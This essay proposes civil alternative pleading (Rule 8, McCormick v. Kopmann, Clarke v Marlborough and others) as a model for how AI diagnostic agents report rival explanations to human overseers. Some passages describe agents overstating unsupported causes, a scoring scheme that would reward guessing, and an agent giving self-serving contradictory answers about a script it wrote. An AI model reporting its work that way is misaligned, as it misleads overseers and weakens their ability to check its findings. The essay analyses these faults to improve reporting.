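# Alternative Pleading as a Model for How AI Systems Report Uncertain Findings

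## What a court complaint and an AI report have in common

In civil litigation, alternative pleading means giving two or more accounts of the same events because the party making them does not know which is true. The accounts may contradict one another. American courts generally accept this if the party states each account separately. They are less tolerant of a party that joins its accounts with "or" in a single sentence, leaving its opponent to guess what it must answer.

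AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model chooses its own steps and uses tools such as database searches, now face much the same drafting problem. An agent investigates a failure, finds evidence that fits more than one explanation, and has to write a report for someone who will act on it. The pleading rules could serve as a model for that report. Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so it is a proposal, and differences between the two settings limit how far it applies.

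### From complaint to judgment

A civil case in a US federal court begins when one party, the plaintiff, files a complaint with the court and delivers a copy to the defendant, the party it blames. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff uses the complaint to describe its injury, explain how the defendant caused it and ask the court for a remedy, often money. A complaint is a type of pleading, a document in which a party sets out its claims or defences. Each separately stated claim is called a count, and it can succeed or fail independently of the others. A tenant whose ceiling collapsed might bring one count against the landlord for neglecting repairs and another against the plumber who worked upstairs the week before.

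At this stage the complaint contains only allegations. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Glossary of Terms* defines an allegation as a statement of claimed fact, and it remains only a claim until somebody proves it. The defendant usually has 21 days to answer. *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, the federal rules on pleading, requires the defendant to admit each allegation, deny it, or state that they lack the knowledge to form a belief, which counts as a denial. The court treats any allegation the defendant doesn't deny as admitted, except for the amount of damages. A defendant can't sensibly admit or deny a sentence without knowing what it asserts, so one who faces a hopelessly vague complaint may first ask the court to order a more definite statement.

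The two sides then gather evidence through discovery, in which each must give the other documents and information, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. The great majority of civil cases end before trial, through a judge's ruling or a settlement, according to a U.S. Courts guide for journalists. If a civil case does go to trial, the plaintiff normally bears the burden of proof, which Purdue Global Law School defines as the duty to prove the allegations. The plaintiff meets this burden by showing that its claims are more likely true than not. The court then enters judgment.

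A complaint therefore opens an inquiry, often long before anyone decides what happened. Even so, Rule 11 requires the person who signs it to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its factual claims have evidence behind them. The signer may also include claims that lack evidence so far but will probably have it after further investigation, as long as the signer specifically identifies them.

The first purpose of a complaint is to give notice, since it does not have to prove anything. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this in *Conley v. Gibson* (1957). Black railway workers in Houston had sued their union, alleging that it refused to help them after the railroad pretended to abolish 45 jobs held by Black employees and then put white workers into nearly all of them. The union objected that the complaint lacked specific facts. The Court held that the rules require only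 a short and plain statement giving the defendant "fair notice" of the claim and its grounds, since discovery would bring out the detail later. The Court also said that pleading exists to help reach a proper decision on the merits, and that a single mistake by counsel should not decide the case.

A badly written complaint can still give fair notice. H2O's *Dioguardi v. Durning*, a chapter in an open law casebook, reproduces a complaint that a man without a lawyer wrote about missing bottles of "medicinal extracts". The grammar is shaky and the legal theory is unclear. But he identified the clerk who had promised him the goods, the company that got them, the two prices in dispute and the number of bottles, so a defendant could at least start checking his claims. An appeals court let the case go forward, though the casebook treats the complaint as the limit of what courts will tolerate.

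Fifty years after *Conley*, the Supreme Court required more of a complaint in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, 550 U.S. 544 (2007). The plaintiffs accused regional telephone companies of conspiring not to compete, and their evidence was that the companies had all behaved alike. That behaviour was as consistent with each company pursuing its own interest as with a conspiracy. The Court held that facts merely consistent with wrongdoing are not enough, and that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest it. Part of the Court's reasoning was that discovery is expensive, so the threat of it can push a defendant who did nothing wrong to settle. Legal scholars disagree about how much of *Conley* survives; *Notice Pleading in Exile* collects later opinions in which judges still apply *Conley*'s fair-notice standard.

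*Twombly*'s lesson about ambiguous facts applies directly to AI reports. If the evidence fits a guilty and an innocent explanation equally well, it does not support asserting the guilty one. But the reader of an agent's report may want to hear about a possible theft on evidence far too weak for a lawsuit, because the report does not force anyone to defend a lawsuit.

### An agent that reports to an overseer

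*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in a similar situation at the technology company Meta. The agent, also called Diviner, performs root-cause analysis, the search for the original fault behind a failure in a computer system. In one recurring incident, servers suddenly reject requests and crash. The cause may be a failure in another service, test traffic, a recent software or configuration change, or requests in an incompatible form, and each calls for different evidence and a different repair. Diviner investigates and reports to human responders, who decide what to do. The responders are the overseer, meaning the person or team responsible for acting on an AI system's report.

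The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, marks each as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links each mark to the observations behind it. This is close to a complaint in separate counts, though the designers did not take the idea from law. They also distinguish a search that found nothing from a search that failed. A database query that times out is no evidence that the symptom is absent, and an agent that treats it as evidence will mark a hypothesis as refuted without having tested it.

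Across the scored investigations, Diviner identified the exact cause 45% of the time and gave a useful direction 60% of the time, so an overseer often has to work with an incomplete answer. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a plausible but unsupported answer is worse than an unresolved one, because it can divert attention and delay the repair, while an unresolved result leaves the responder still investigating. Other diagnostic agents return ranked lists. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had their agents rank several fault hypotheses, each with the suspected component, the type of fault, the path along which it spread and a justification. The workflow in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which investigates software faults in autonomous heavy vehicles, placed the faulty file among its top three hypotheses in 10 of 12 industrial incidents,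 compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. Twelve incidents is a small sample, and even when the faulty file is in the top three, someone still has to find out which one it is.

Like a complaint, an AI report reaches its reader before the facts are settled, and the reader must do something in response. The overseer needs what might be called actionable notice, meaning enough information to know what the agent alleges, on what grounds, and what to do or check next. This is more than *Conley* required, because a defendant was often present at the events and has every reason to contest the complaint, while an overseer may know nothing about the matter beyond the report and must judge the allegations as well as respond to them. There is also no rule that assigns the burden of proof between an agent and its overseer, as court rules assign it to a plaintiff.

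### The missing payment records

One invented example will serve throughout. A company moves its payment records to a new database over a weekend, using a migration script, a small program that copies the data across and tidies up the old copy. On Monday an AI agent that checks the accounts finds a block of records missing. The deletion log shows that a single command removed all of them, at an hour when the script was running, from the account that the script uses. There are two explanations:

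- **A:** the migration script was faulty and deleted the records.
- **B:** someone deleted the records with a stolen credential, that is, with the account's password or key.

The log entry would look the same either way. Because one command did all the damage, A and B can't both be true. Other explanations, such as an employee's mistake, are possible, but the example leaves them out. If A is true, somebody should repair the script before it runs again, whereas if B is true, an intruder may still have access.

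A conflict between two explanations like this differs from uncertainty within one. If the agent knew that the script was to blame but not whether 400 or 450 records were lost, it could report the range, and the overseer could plan for the middle or the worst case. There is no middle case between a faulty script and a thief, and a more precise count of the lost records would not help the overseer decide between them, since both explanations predict the same number.

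Evidence that comes out differently under A and under B would help. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) calls an experiment "discriminating" if its outcome depends on which fault is present. Running the script again on a copy of the old database would be one such experiment. If the same records vanish from the copy, A becomes much more likely, and if they all stay, B does. The researchers let seven language models experiment on simulated gene networks, each with one hidden fault. When an available experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, the models ran at least one such experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of sessions. They were right in only 30% of those sessions. When shown a result that fit two causes almost equally well, they recognised it as uninformative in only 30% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, and usually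 chose the cause whose prediction was numerically closer. The deletion log in the example is this kind of result. Newer models may do better, but an overseer could not assume so.

Writers usually signal doubt with hedges such as "might", "could", "may" and "possibly", all of which *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes in its list of hedges. The linguist George Lakoff laid the foundations for the study of hedging in 1973. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts his view that belonging to a category is often a matter of degree and that hedges make a statement fuzzier or less fuzzy. A hedge shows that there is doubt, and roughly how much, but not which part of the statement is in doubt. For example, "Some records may have been lost to a script error" could express uncertainty about the number of records, the script,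 or whether anything is missing at all.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. If an agent gives a hundred findings 70% confidence and about seventy turn out right, it is well calibrated at that level. Verbal hedges can be calibrated too. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) pairs hedging phrases with the spread of confidence that readers (here, a group of language models) take from them, then rewrites an answer with phrases that suit a target level. Whether a model's hedges reflect what it has grounds to believe is a separate question, and the evidence is mixed at best. Even if "probably the script" were perfectly calibrated, the overseer would know how much to trust A but not that the alternative was a thief.

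Overcommitment, the opposite fault to empty hedging, is when an agent asserts one account more firmly than its evidence allows. It often starts well before the agent writes its report. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) uses "premature commitment" for an agent that settles early on one reading in a way that shuts out useful revision. Repeating the investigation is a poor safeguard because the agent can keep giving the same wrong answer. Mehta and Datta ran one older model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 questions. On 21 of the 94 questions they could analyse, the model was right in at most a fifth of its runs but still gave the same answer in most of them.

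Suppose the agent with the missing records reports that the migration script deleted the payment records. The overseer has the script repaired, restores the records from a backup and closes the matter. If B was true, the stolen credential still works. If A was true, the outcome is fine, but the agent still had no grounds for choosing A. Such confident single explanations also reach the public. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, mentions a headline that blamed an agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

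Or suppose the agent writes, "A script error and/or unauthorised access may have occurred." No later discovery is likely to prove this wrong. But the agent has told the overseer less than the man with the missing bottles told his opponent. It has left out the log, the account and the hour, and hasn't said which check would tell the two explanations apart. The "and/or" also allows for both causes at once, although the single command rules that out.

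The agent knew more than either report conveys. A fuller account of both possibilities might let the overseer act sooner and more safely, or it might only give the overseer more to read and still leave them with the decision the company had hoped the agent would make.

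## Stating inconsistent accounts separately

If the agent gave two full accounts, one blaming the faulty script and the other the stolen credential, its report would contradict itself, and many readers would think that was a mistake. American courts allow such contradictions in a complaint, under conditions that keep the writer honest and let the other side respond. An agent's report could meet most of those conditions.

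### The federal rule

Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 8*, allows a party to plead inconsistent accounts. Paragraph (d)(2) lets a party state a claim or defence in two or more ways, "alternatively or hypothetically", in one count or in separate ones. When a party pleads alternative versions, the pleading is sufficient "if any one of them is sufficient". Paragraph (d)(3) lets a party bring "as many separate claims or defenses as it has, regardless of consistency". Paragraph (d)(1) requires each allegation to be simple, concise and direct, so a party with two accounts must still state both plainly.

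A statement is sufficient if its truth would entitle the party to a remedy. In the count against the plumber, the tenant with the collapsed ceiling writes that the plumber either cut through a pipe or noticed an old leak and told the landlord about it. Telling the landlord is no ground for suing the plumber, but cutting through a pipe may well be, so the count can proceed. The tenant still has to prove later that the plumber cut through a pipe. Under what could be called the any-one-suffices rule, a statement in the alternative is sufficient if at least one of its alternatives is. Some older courts instead rejected the whole count if one alternative was defective.

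Other American courts have adopted the same rule or a similar one. D.C. Courts' *Rule 8. General Rules of Pleading* is identical to the federal rule, and the U.S. Tax Court's *Rule 31. General Rules of Pleading* (2023) also permits inconsistent alternatives.

### A widow's two accounts

On the evening of 21 November 1956, Lorence Kopmann's truck collided with Lewis McCormick's car on the main street of Gifford, Illinois, and McCormick died. His widow did not see the crash and did not know who was to blame. Her lawsuit, *McCormick v. Kopmann*, reached an Illinois appeals court in 1959 and shows how alternative pleading works from the complaint to the verdict.

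In Count I she alleged that Kopmann had carelessly driven across the centre line and that her husband had been driving with ordinary care. In Count IV, which she pleaded "in the alternative to Count I", she alleged that three tavern owners, Anna, John and Mary Huls, had sold her husband enough alcohol to make him drunk, and that his drunkenness had caused the crash. Illinois's Dram Shop Act made sellers of alcohol liable for harm that resulted from a customer's intoxication.

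The two counts could not both succeed. The widow could recover from Kopmann only if her husband's carelessness had not contributed to the crash, and under Illinois law voluntary drunkenness did not excuse carelessness. Kopmann asked the trial judge to dismiss the complaint because its counts contradicted each other. He also argued that the widow had admitted in Count IV that drink caused the accident. The judge refused to dismiss the complaint, and one jury heard both counts together.

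The widow's witnesses said that McCormick's car was in its own lane and the truck had crossed the centre line. They also said that he had drunk one bottle of beer in Penfield and one or two in Gifford. Roy Lowe, who had spent the afternoon and evening with McCormick and was sitting beside him when the truck hit, thought he was sober. Kopmann's witnesses said that McCormick's car was standing backed across the centre line with only its parking lights on, and that his breath smelled of alcohol. The tavern owners, who were Kopmann's co-defendants, disputed the drinking with him as well as with the widow. They called witnesses who thought McCormick was not drunk, several of whom said that he had drunk nothing in the Gifford tavern.

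The judge told the jurors that Illinois law lets a party plead facts in the alternative when uncertain which are true, and that it was the jury's job to decide what had happened. The jury awarded $15,500 against Kopmann and found the tavern owners not liable. Kopmann appealed and lost.

The appeals court agreed with him that the two counts were mutually exclusive, but held that this was no reason to dismiss either. An Illinois statute modelled on the federal rule allowed a party "in doubt as to which of two or more statements of fact is true" to state them in the alternative, whether or not they were consistent. The court also thought the statute sensible because it let one trial settle the whole dispute. If the widow had brought two separate lawsuits instead, Kopmann could have told one jury that McCormick was drunk, and the tavern owners could have told the other that he was sober and Kopmann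 had crossed the line. She would have lost both cases if each jury believed the defendant in front of it, even though at least one jury must have been wrong.

The appeals court judged the evidence for each count separately, as it had judged the allegations. Even if McCormick was drunk, none of the widow's witnesses had linked his drinking to the collision, and the court thought the trial judge should have thrown out Count IV before it reached the jury. That did not weaken Count I. The widow also did not have to choose between her accounts before the jury did. But the court pointed out that she took a risk by offering evidence for both, since proof of one tends to undermine the other in jurors' minds.

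An agent could judge its explanations separately in the same way. It would list any evidence of an intruder under the stolen credential, and any evidence of a fault in the code under the script. It should be careful about inferring that one explanation is true because the other fails. That inference works in the invented example, which rules out every other explanation, but a real list is seldom complete, and the widow could have lost on both counts.

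### Marking the alternatives

In an older Illinois case, *Keeshan v. Elgin*, a railway had put a drunken passenger off a train, and he fell from a nearby bridge and died. The plaintiff alleged in the same count that the passenger had taken due care and had been intoxicated. The court threw out the count because the two allegations "neutralize each other", but added that the plaintiff could have made them in separate counts.

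Inconsistent allegations go in separate counts because everything within a count is normally joined by an unwritten "and". To win on a count, the plaintiff must show that all its essential allegations are true together. If two of them cannot both be true, no evidence could prove the count, and the defendant has nothing in particular to deny. Moving one of them into its own count replaces the "and" with an "or", so that each count describes something that could have happened.

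Joining two accounts with "or" matters more than putting them in separate paragraphs. Federal Rule 8(d)(2) allows alternatives within a single count, and Illinois revised its statute in 1955 to make clear that it allowed them too. But a party can't make two flat assertions and leave the reader to guess that they are meant as alternatives. Steven and Karen Holman, a married couple who both worked for the Indiana Department of Transportation, lost a case this way. They alleged that the same foreman had sexually harassed each of them on separate occasions, and they sued under Title VII, the federal law against discrimination at work. The court read Title VII as covering only harassment that treats one sex worse than the other, and reasoned that if the foreman had harassed both of them, he had not discriminated.

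In *Holman v. State of Indiana* (2000), the Holmans argued late in the appeal that they had pleaded in the alternative, claiming that their supervisor had harassed one or the other of them. Judge Manion answered that they had raised the point too late and that their complaint could not be read that way anyway. He wrote that a party needs no special words but must use a form from which a reader can reasonably infer that the statements are alternatives. An alternative claim usually has the form "either-or", and a hypothetical one "if-then". The Holmans had instead "pleaded in tandem", asserting both incidents without qualification, and the court would not rewrite their allegations.

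An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it writes in one bullet point that a fault in the migration script deleted the payment records, and in the next that an intruder deleted them with a stolen credential. The agent may have meant these as alternatives, but the overseer is left with two contradictory claims, or may conclude that there were two deletions. Adding "Either" and "or", or a heading such as "Two possible causes, of which at most one is true", would prevent this.

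### Genuine doubt and the duty to inquire

The Illinois statute protected a party "in doubt", and the *McCormick* court read those words to mean that a party who knows which account is true may not also plead the false one. It cited *Church v. Adler*, in which an injured woman had alleged in one count that she would be "sick, sore, lame and disordered" for the rest of her life and in another that she had recovered. She knew the state of her own health, so the court told her to strike out the false allegation. McCormick's widow had no such knowledge, and the person who could best have told her what happened was dead. The court also noted that Kopmann had spent the trial trying to prove that McCormick was drunk, so he was poorly placed to argue that she should have known this was untrue.

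Doubt is genuine when the reporter does not know, and could not be expected to know, which alternative is true. What a person could be expected to know is mostly what they saw, did or felt, but for an agent it has to include what the agent could have looked up. If the company records where each sign-in came from, and the agent has permission to read that record but hasn't, its doubt about the stolen credential is not yet genuine. It should read the record first and plead alternatives if the doubt remains. If the agent tries and the query times out, the doubt is genuine for now, and the report should state that the query failed.

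American lawyers have a comparable duty under Rule 11, which applies to alternatives and everything else in a pleading. Rule 8 used to include a reminder of this, and the duty remains even though the 2007 rewording dropped the reminder. Rule 11 allows a claim that still awaits evidence only "if specifically so identified", as quoted by Counsel Stack. Similarly, Rule 11(b)(4) requires denials to be warranted on the evidence or, if specifically so identified, reasonably based on belief or a lack of information.

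The duty to investigate and the allowance for claims awaiting evidence are both fairly recent. Before 1983, on a literal reading of the rule, a lawyer only had to read the pleading and honestly certify that there were good grounds for it. An amendment that year added an express duty to investigate. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, a further amendment in 1993 let parties include contentions that had no support yet. The 1993 amendment also made penalties optional for judges and created a "safe harbor" for anyone who withdraws an objectionable filing, now within 21 days of the other side's challenge. The Center was surveying opinion on proposals to reverse much of this, so the 1993 changes had opponents.

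Rule 11 requires each alternative to have some evidence of its own, or an honest statement that the evidence is still to come. It does not require each alternative to be more likely than not. That would abolish alternative pleading, because two accounts that exclude each other cannot both have a probability above one half.

Many AI reports would improve if unsupported findings had to be "specifically so identified." A general warning at the end that some findings may be inaccurate would not meet this requirement, because it does not show which ones. In the payments example, the agent could tell the overseer which allegation lacks support and whom to ask by writing beside the stolen-credential explanation: "There is no direct evidence of an intruder so far. The security team holds the sign-in records, which should show whether anyone used this account from outside the company."

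The comparison is weaker on enforcement. A lawyer who signs a baseless complaint risks a penalty and a damaged reputation, but an agent risks neither. The company therefore has to enforce the duty itself, for example by checking a sample of reports against the searches the agent ran.

### Why an alternative is not an admission

Besides objecting to the inconsistency, Kopmann argued that the widow had admitted her husband was drunk by alleging it, so her claim against him should fail. The trial judge allowed Kopmann's lawyer to read Count IV to the jury as an admission. The appeals court doubted that this was proper and rejected the idea that the allegation bound her. It held that someone who pleads alternatives in good faith and genuine doubt "is not 'admitting' anything other than his uncertainty".

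Otherwise the permission would be, in the court's phrase, "a legal snare". Parties would be encouraged to state every account they had grounds for, and each account would then be used to defeat the others. A careful lawyer would therefore leave out the weaker account, and the other side would get less notice of what might come up at trial.

Two federal judges disagreed about the limits of this protection in a Missouri case. In January 1977, eleven-year-old Ronald Garman got off his school bus outside his parents' farm, and the bus ran over and killed him. His parents sued the driver, Maurice Griffin, for failing to look out for the boy. Shortly before the legal deadline, they added a claim against a company they thought had sold the bus, alleging that the position of the mirrors kept the driver from seeing everything in the bus's path. They had named the wrong company, and the court dismissed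 that claim. At trial, Griffin's lawyer read the jury the mirror allegation from the parents' own complaint, which suggested that Griffin might not have been able to see the child. The jury found for Griffin.

Writing for the majority of the appeals court in *Garman v. Griffin* (1981), Judge Woods ordered a new trial. He accepted that a party's allegations can often be used as evidence against it. For example, a plaintiff who blames an icy road for an accident that turns out to have happened on the Fourth of July should expect the jury to hear about that allegation. But the parents' claim against the company was tentative, made to keep an option open while they investigated. Woods thought it unfair to make people give up a possible claim for fear that an opponent would quote it.

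Judge Arnold agreed in his dissent that a true alternative should not count as an admission, but he pointed out that the parents had not pleaded one. They had blamed the "concurring acts and omissions" of the driver and the company, meaning that both were at fault, and their lawyer had certified that there was good ground for saying so. Griffin's lawyer was only reading back what the parents had asserted. Arnold's distinction is the better one for report writing, though the majority's result seems kinder to the Garmans. Nobody should later quote an explanation as a finding if the agent marked it as an alternative, but the overseer is entitled to hold the agent to an explanation it asserted outright.

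A company can break the no-admission rule by accident in more than one way. A manager might copy the stolen-credential paragraph into an email to the insurer without the script paragraph beside it, and the company would appear to have reported a theft. A less obvious danger arises if the developer scores reports by counting each false explanation as one error. A report that gives both A and B then always contains at least one error, because they cannot both be true. An agent that always guesses A and is right half the time averages only half an error per report. Training the agent on those scores would reward guessing.

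Dropping penalties altogether would also be a mistake, since an agent could then list anything. The other two conditions prevent this by protecting an alternative from penalty only if the doubt is genuine and the agent either gives some evidence for the account or says it has none yet.

### Vouching for alternatives in England

Alternative pleading is harder to reconcile with the rules of English courts, because each party must sign a statement of truth certifying that they believe the facts they plead. Anyone who knowingly signs a false statement can face proceedings for contempt of court. This requirement appears to rule out contradictory accounts, since nobody can honestly believe both.

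The question came up in a lawsuit that the painter Francis Bacon's executor, Brian Clarke, brought against Bacon's former gallery, Marlborough. Clarke originally claimed that Bacon had trusted the gallery to treat him fairly and that it had profited from his trust. He then wanted to add a second account. In March 1978 Bacon had apparently agreed to move to a New York gallery, but two weeks later he decided to stay. Clarke alleged that Marlborough had kept him by threatening to obstruct his access to money in Switzerland and expose him to the tax authorities. The evidence for this was thin. The New York dealer, Arnold Glimcher, recalled hearing about the threats at the time but could no longer say for certain who had told him.

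In *Clarke v Marlborough Fine Art (London) Ltd & Anor* (2001), Mr Justice Patten would not let Clarke plead the two accounts as a single case, but would let him plead them as alternatives. A man who stays with a gallery because it is blackmailing him does not also believe that it is giving him a fair deal. By signing, Clarke would affirm only his honest belief that, on one set of facts or the other, the gallery had used improper influence over Bacon. Patten pointed out that executors often have to investigate events they did not witness, years afterwards, and that making them choose an account early would force them to rely on incomplete information. He would have refused any alternative that was pure speculation, but thought Glimcher's recollection was enough to plead on. He left the trial to decide whether anyone had made the threats. He admitted some hesitation and asked the rule-makers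 for clearer guidance.

An agent can be in Clarke's position. Suppose it puts the probability of a faulty script at 55% and of a stolen credential at 40%, with 5% for everything else. It should not assert either explanation alone. But the two exclude each other, so their probabilities add, and it can say with 95% confidence that one of them is the cause.

In *Binks v Securicor Omega Express* (2003), the Court of Appeal relied on Patten's ruling and extended it. An injured man had given one version of events and the defendant another, and the man wanted to add a claim that would succeed even if the court accepted the defendant's version. According to Litigation Letter's *Alternatives*, the defendant objected that the man could not sign a statement of truth about facts he disputed. The court let the man plead the alternative without signing one.

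Unlike Clarke or McCormick's widow, Binks had little doubt about what had happened and stood by his own account. Stephenson's *Fraudulent claims* criticises the decision for this reason, as inconsistent with the purpose of statements of truth. He argues that it exposes defendants and their insurers to an untruthful claimant who may, as one of the judges put it, "succeed on the basis of a version of events which he has denied". The worry is fair, but if a defendant's own account shows that it was at fault, it is hard to see why the defendant should escape liability because the claimant remembered things differently.

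Later courts have limited such claims. Maitland Chambers' *Kathleen Bleasdale & John Cariss v Deborah Forster* (2011) summarises a case in which two investors said that a businesswoman had tricked them by claiming to have secured a valuable contract. They also wanted to plead an alternative based on her own account of what she had told them. The judge agreed that this was possible in principle but refused it on the evidence. On her account, she had told them enough to make clear that the contract was no longer viable, so she had not deceived them.

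Courts have also disagreed about how coherent each account must be at the start. Mrs Evans, who had suffered a brain injury in a road accident, sued her former lawyers. She alleged that she had lacked the mental capacity to settle her claim against the driver, which would make the settlement void, and also that the lawyers had let her settle for too little. DAC Beachcroft's *For the sake of argument?* (2020) reports that a High Court judge found these allegations inconsistent and struck out the claim. If the settlement was void, she could still pursue the driver and had lost nothing through her lawyers. The judge held that each alternative must be consistent "on its own terms". According to the headnote in Thomson Reuters' *Evans v Betesh Partnership (A Firm)* (2022), a further appeal reversed the striking-out, partly because the case was at a very early stage. It is still sound advice to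 make each account in a report coherent by itself, because an agent can fix a muddled account much more easily than a litigant can.

The most useful English example of how to lay out inconsistent accounts is a draft pleading that Mrs Justice Joanna Smith quotes in *Seema Ashraf v Attarian & Ors* (2023). A man had agreed in 2008 to sell a London house for £1.25 million, and an employee of the solicitors stole most of the money that the buyer's bank had advanced. After the seller died, his executor did not know whether the firm had credited the money to him and paid off his mortgage before the theft. His estate's loss depended on the answer. She stated at the start of her draft that the details were "outside the knowledge of the Claimant", then gave two accounts, headed "Alternative Factual Case A" and "Alternative Factual Case B". Both began with the bank advancing the money on 7 March 2008,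 but they differed on whether the firm then credited the seller.

This layout is close to what an overseer needs. The shared facts show what the agent is sure of, and the point where the accounts diverge shows what to check. The executor adopted it only after circulating a draft that asserted just the first account. When her opponents relied on that draft, she would not say whether she stood by it, which another judge called unsatisfactory.

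### "Either", "even if" and the borrowed kettle

Lawyers use "in the alternative" both for accounts they are unsure about, like the widow's, and for fallback positions, like Binks's. They can also use it to disguise nonsense, which Richard "Racehorse" Haynes, a Texas defence lawyer, mocked at an American Bar Association seminar in the late 1970s. He imagined being sued over a dog bite and answering that his dog doesn't bite, or in the alternative that it was tied up that night, that he doesn't believe the plaintiff was really bitten, and that he doesn't have a dog.

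An earlier version of the joke appears in Sigmund Freud's *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900). A man borrows a kettle, and his neighbour accuses him of returning it damaged. He replies that he returned it in perfect condition, that it already had holes in it when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it at all. Any one of these answers would clear him, but he asserts all three, and they can't all be true. People now call this kettle logic.

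If Haynes means all four of his statements at once, his defence is kettle logic too. Three of them can be true together, since a dog that doesn't bite can be tied up on a night when nobody is bitten. But his claim to have no dog contradicts his statements that his dog doesn't bite and that it was tied up.

Joining the statements with "either ... or" removes the contradiction but not the dishonesty. "Either my dog was tied up that night or I don't have a dog" could be true, but Haynes must know whether he owns a dog, just as the woman in *Church v. Adler* knew whether she was well, so he cannot claim to be in doubt. The plaintiff in Haynes's joke could use "either" honestly if the bite happened in the dark, on a street with two loose dogs. The plaintiff could then plead that either Haynes's dog or his neighbour's was responsible, and sue both owners.

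A defendant who wants to keep several lines of defence should normally say "even if". Haynes could say, "I have no dog. Even if the court decides that the stray in my yard is mine, it was tied up that night. Even if it got loose, it did not bite you." He asserts only the first statement outright and offers each of the others in case the court rejects the one before, so the statements do not contradict each other. They must still be honest, because Rule 11 covers denials. If Haynes bought a dog licence last week, he should not sign a pleading that says he has no dog.

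The general form is "not A, but even if A, then B". Elementary logic captures this badly because it treats any "if" statement as true when the "if" part is false. Once Haynes has denied owning a dog, he could claim anything about what follows if he does own one. In ordinary speech, "even if" means that B would still be true if the speaker turned out to be wrong about A, so B needs evidence that does not depend on A being false, which for Haynes would be a witness who saw the dog on its rope.

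An agent can use this form when it has reached a conclusion that the overseer may not share. In the payments example, it might write, "There was no intruder. Even if there was one, Friday's backup is safe, because the stolen credential does not open the backup system." The overseer can check the second sentence without deciding whether there was an intruder, and will want to check it before restoring anything. "Either" would be wrong here because it would imply that the agent is undecided. An agent that is undecided should not write "There was no intruder" just to set up the "even if" sentence.

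Kettle logic is most likely to be a problem when an agent reports on its own work. Suppose the agent had written the migration script itself, and reported that the script copied every record correctly, that the records were already missing from the old database before it ran, and that no records are missing. Each answer would mean the script was not at fault. The overseer should ask which answer the agent is asserting and what evidence supports it, and should not count the number of answers in the agent's favour.

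## When "or" tells the reader too little

The executor in the London house case gave two complete accounts, so her opponents could answer each of them. Courts are less tolerant of a party that joins its alternatives in one sentence with "or" or "and/or". Some of their rules are fussy, and judges have been complaining about one of them since 1757. But in the better rulings, judges identify missing information that the reader needed, and an AI agent can easily leave out the same information.

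### Printing a libel, or causing someone to print it

In 1908 Maine's highest court ruled on two libel suits against the Lewiston Journal Company. In one, the plaintiff, Macurda, alleged that the company had composed, printed and published a libel in a newspaper, or had caused this to be done. The company demurred, meaning it argued that the claim was legally inadequate even if everything in it was true. King (1908), in *Macurda v. Lewiston Journal Co*, agreed, writing that an "or" in a claim's central allegation "completely conceals from the defendant the ground upon which a recovery is claimed". He treated this as a defect of substance that the plaintiff could not dismiss as bad drafting.

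His reasoning came from a criminal libel case two years earlier. In *State v. Singer*, Savage (1906) had thrown out an indictment with the same "or" because rebutting the two accusations may take different evidence. A company accused of printing a libel might prove that its presses were idle that day, but that would not help if the real accusation was that it had paid another printer to print it.

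The same court had accepted almost the same accusation when the prosecutor wrote "and". In *State v. Robbins* (1877), Appleton considered an indictment charging that the defendants "did compose and publish, and cause and procure to be composed and published" a libel. According to the later case of *State v. Berry*, the court held the indictment valid. It is hard to see what the defendants learned from "and" that they would not have learned from "or".

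Some uses of "or" did no harm even under the old rules. The indictment in *State v. Barnes* referred to a "letter, circular, or pamphlet", which left open only how the defendant had published the libel. A pleading could also be too uncertain without containing an "or". The nineteenth-century textbook *Common-Law Pleading* gives the example of a man sued for writing that the plaintiff kept company with swindlers. He pleaded that this was true, and that the plaintiff had defrauded various people. He lost on appeal because he had not described any specific fraud, so the plaintiff had nothing definite to deny.

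### "And/or"

A hundred years after *Macurda*, "and/or" was causing similar trouble in federal courts. J & J Sports Productions owned the rights to a boxing match that an Orlando restaurant had shown without permission. It sued the company that ran the restaurant and the company's director, Carmen Torres. In the sentence at fault, J & J alleged that Torres, "Individually, and as officer, director and/or principal", together with the company "and/or their agents, servants, workmen or employees", had "unlawfully intercepted, received and/or de-scrambled" the signal.

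In *J & J Sports Productions, Inc. v. Torres et al* (2009), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the claim against Torres could mean that she had unscrambled the match herself or told her staff to do it. It could also mean that a worker had done it without her knowledge, which would not make her directly liable. The judge ruled that plaintiffs may plead in the alternative but not "in the ambiguous". J & J had eleven days to rewrite its claim against Torres, while its claim against the company went ahead.

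This is consistent with the any-one-suffices rule, under which one good alternative is enough. J & J's sentence could be read to mean that Torres was liable, but J & J had never stated that reading as an alternative. The judge had to piece that reading together from a sentence that supported several others equally well, and a defendant should not have to do that work for the plaintiff.

In a lawsuit over the antipsychotic drug Seroquel, a Pennsylvania employees' health fund left unclear whether it had received marketing documents, something it could be expected to know or find out from its own files. The fund accused the manufacturer, AstraZeneca, of breaking promises about the drug. To succeed, it normally had to show that it knew of the promises when it paid for the drug. It alleged that marketing documents had been "given or shown to physicians treating" its members "and/or" to the fund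 itself. The judge said the wording suggested that the fund "itself is unsure whether it received any direct marketing information", and refused to credit the allegation.

This account of the ruling comes from Bexis, a lawyer for drug companies who surveyed "and/or" cases in 2009. Bexis's firm was involved in the Seroquel litigation, but not in this part of it. Bell (2009) reported in *Health Fund Takes Seroquel Fraud Suit To 11th Circ* that the fund appealed that August.

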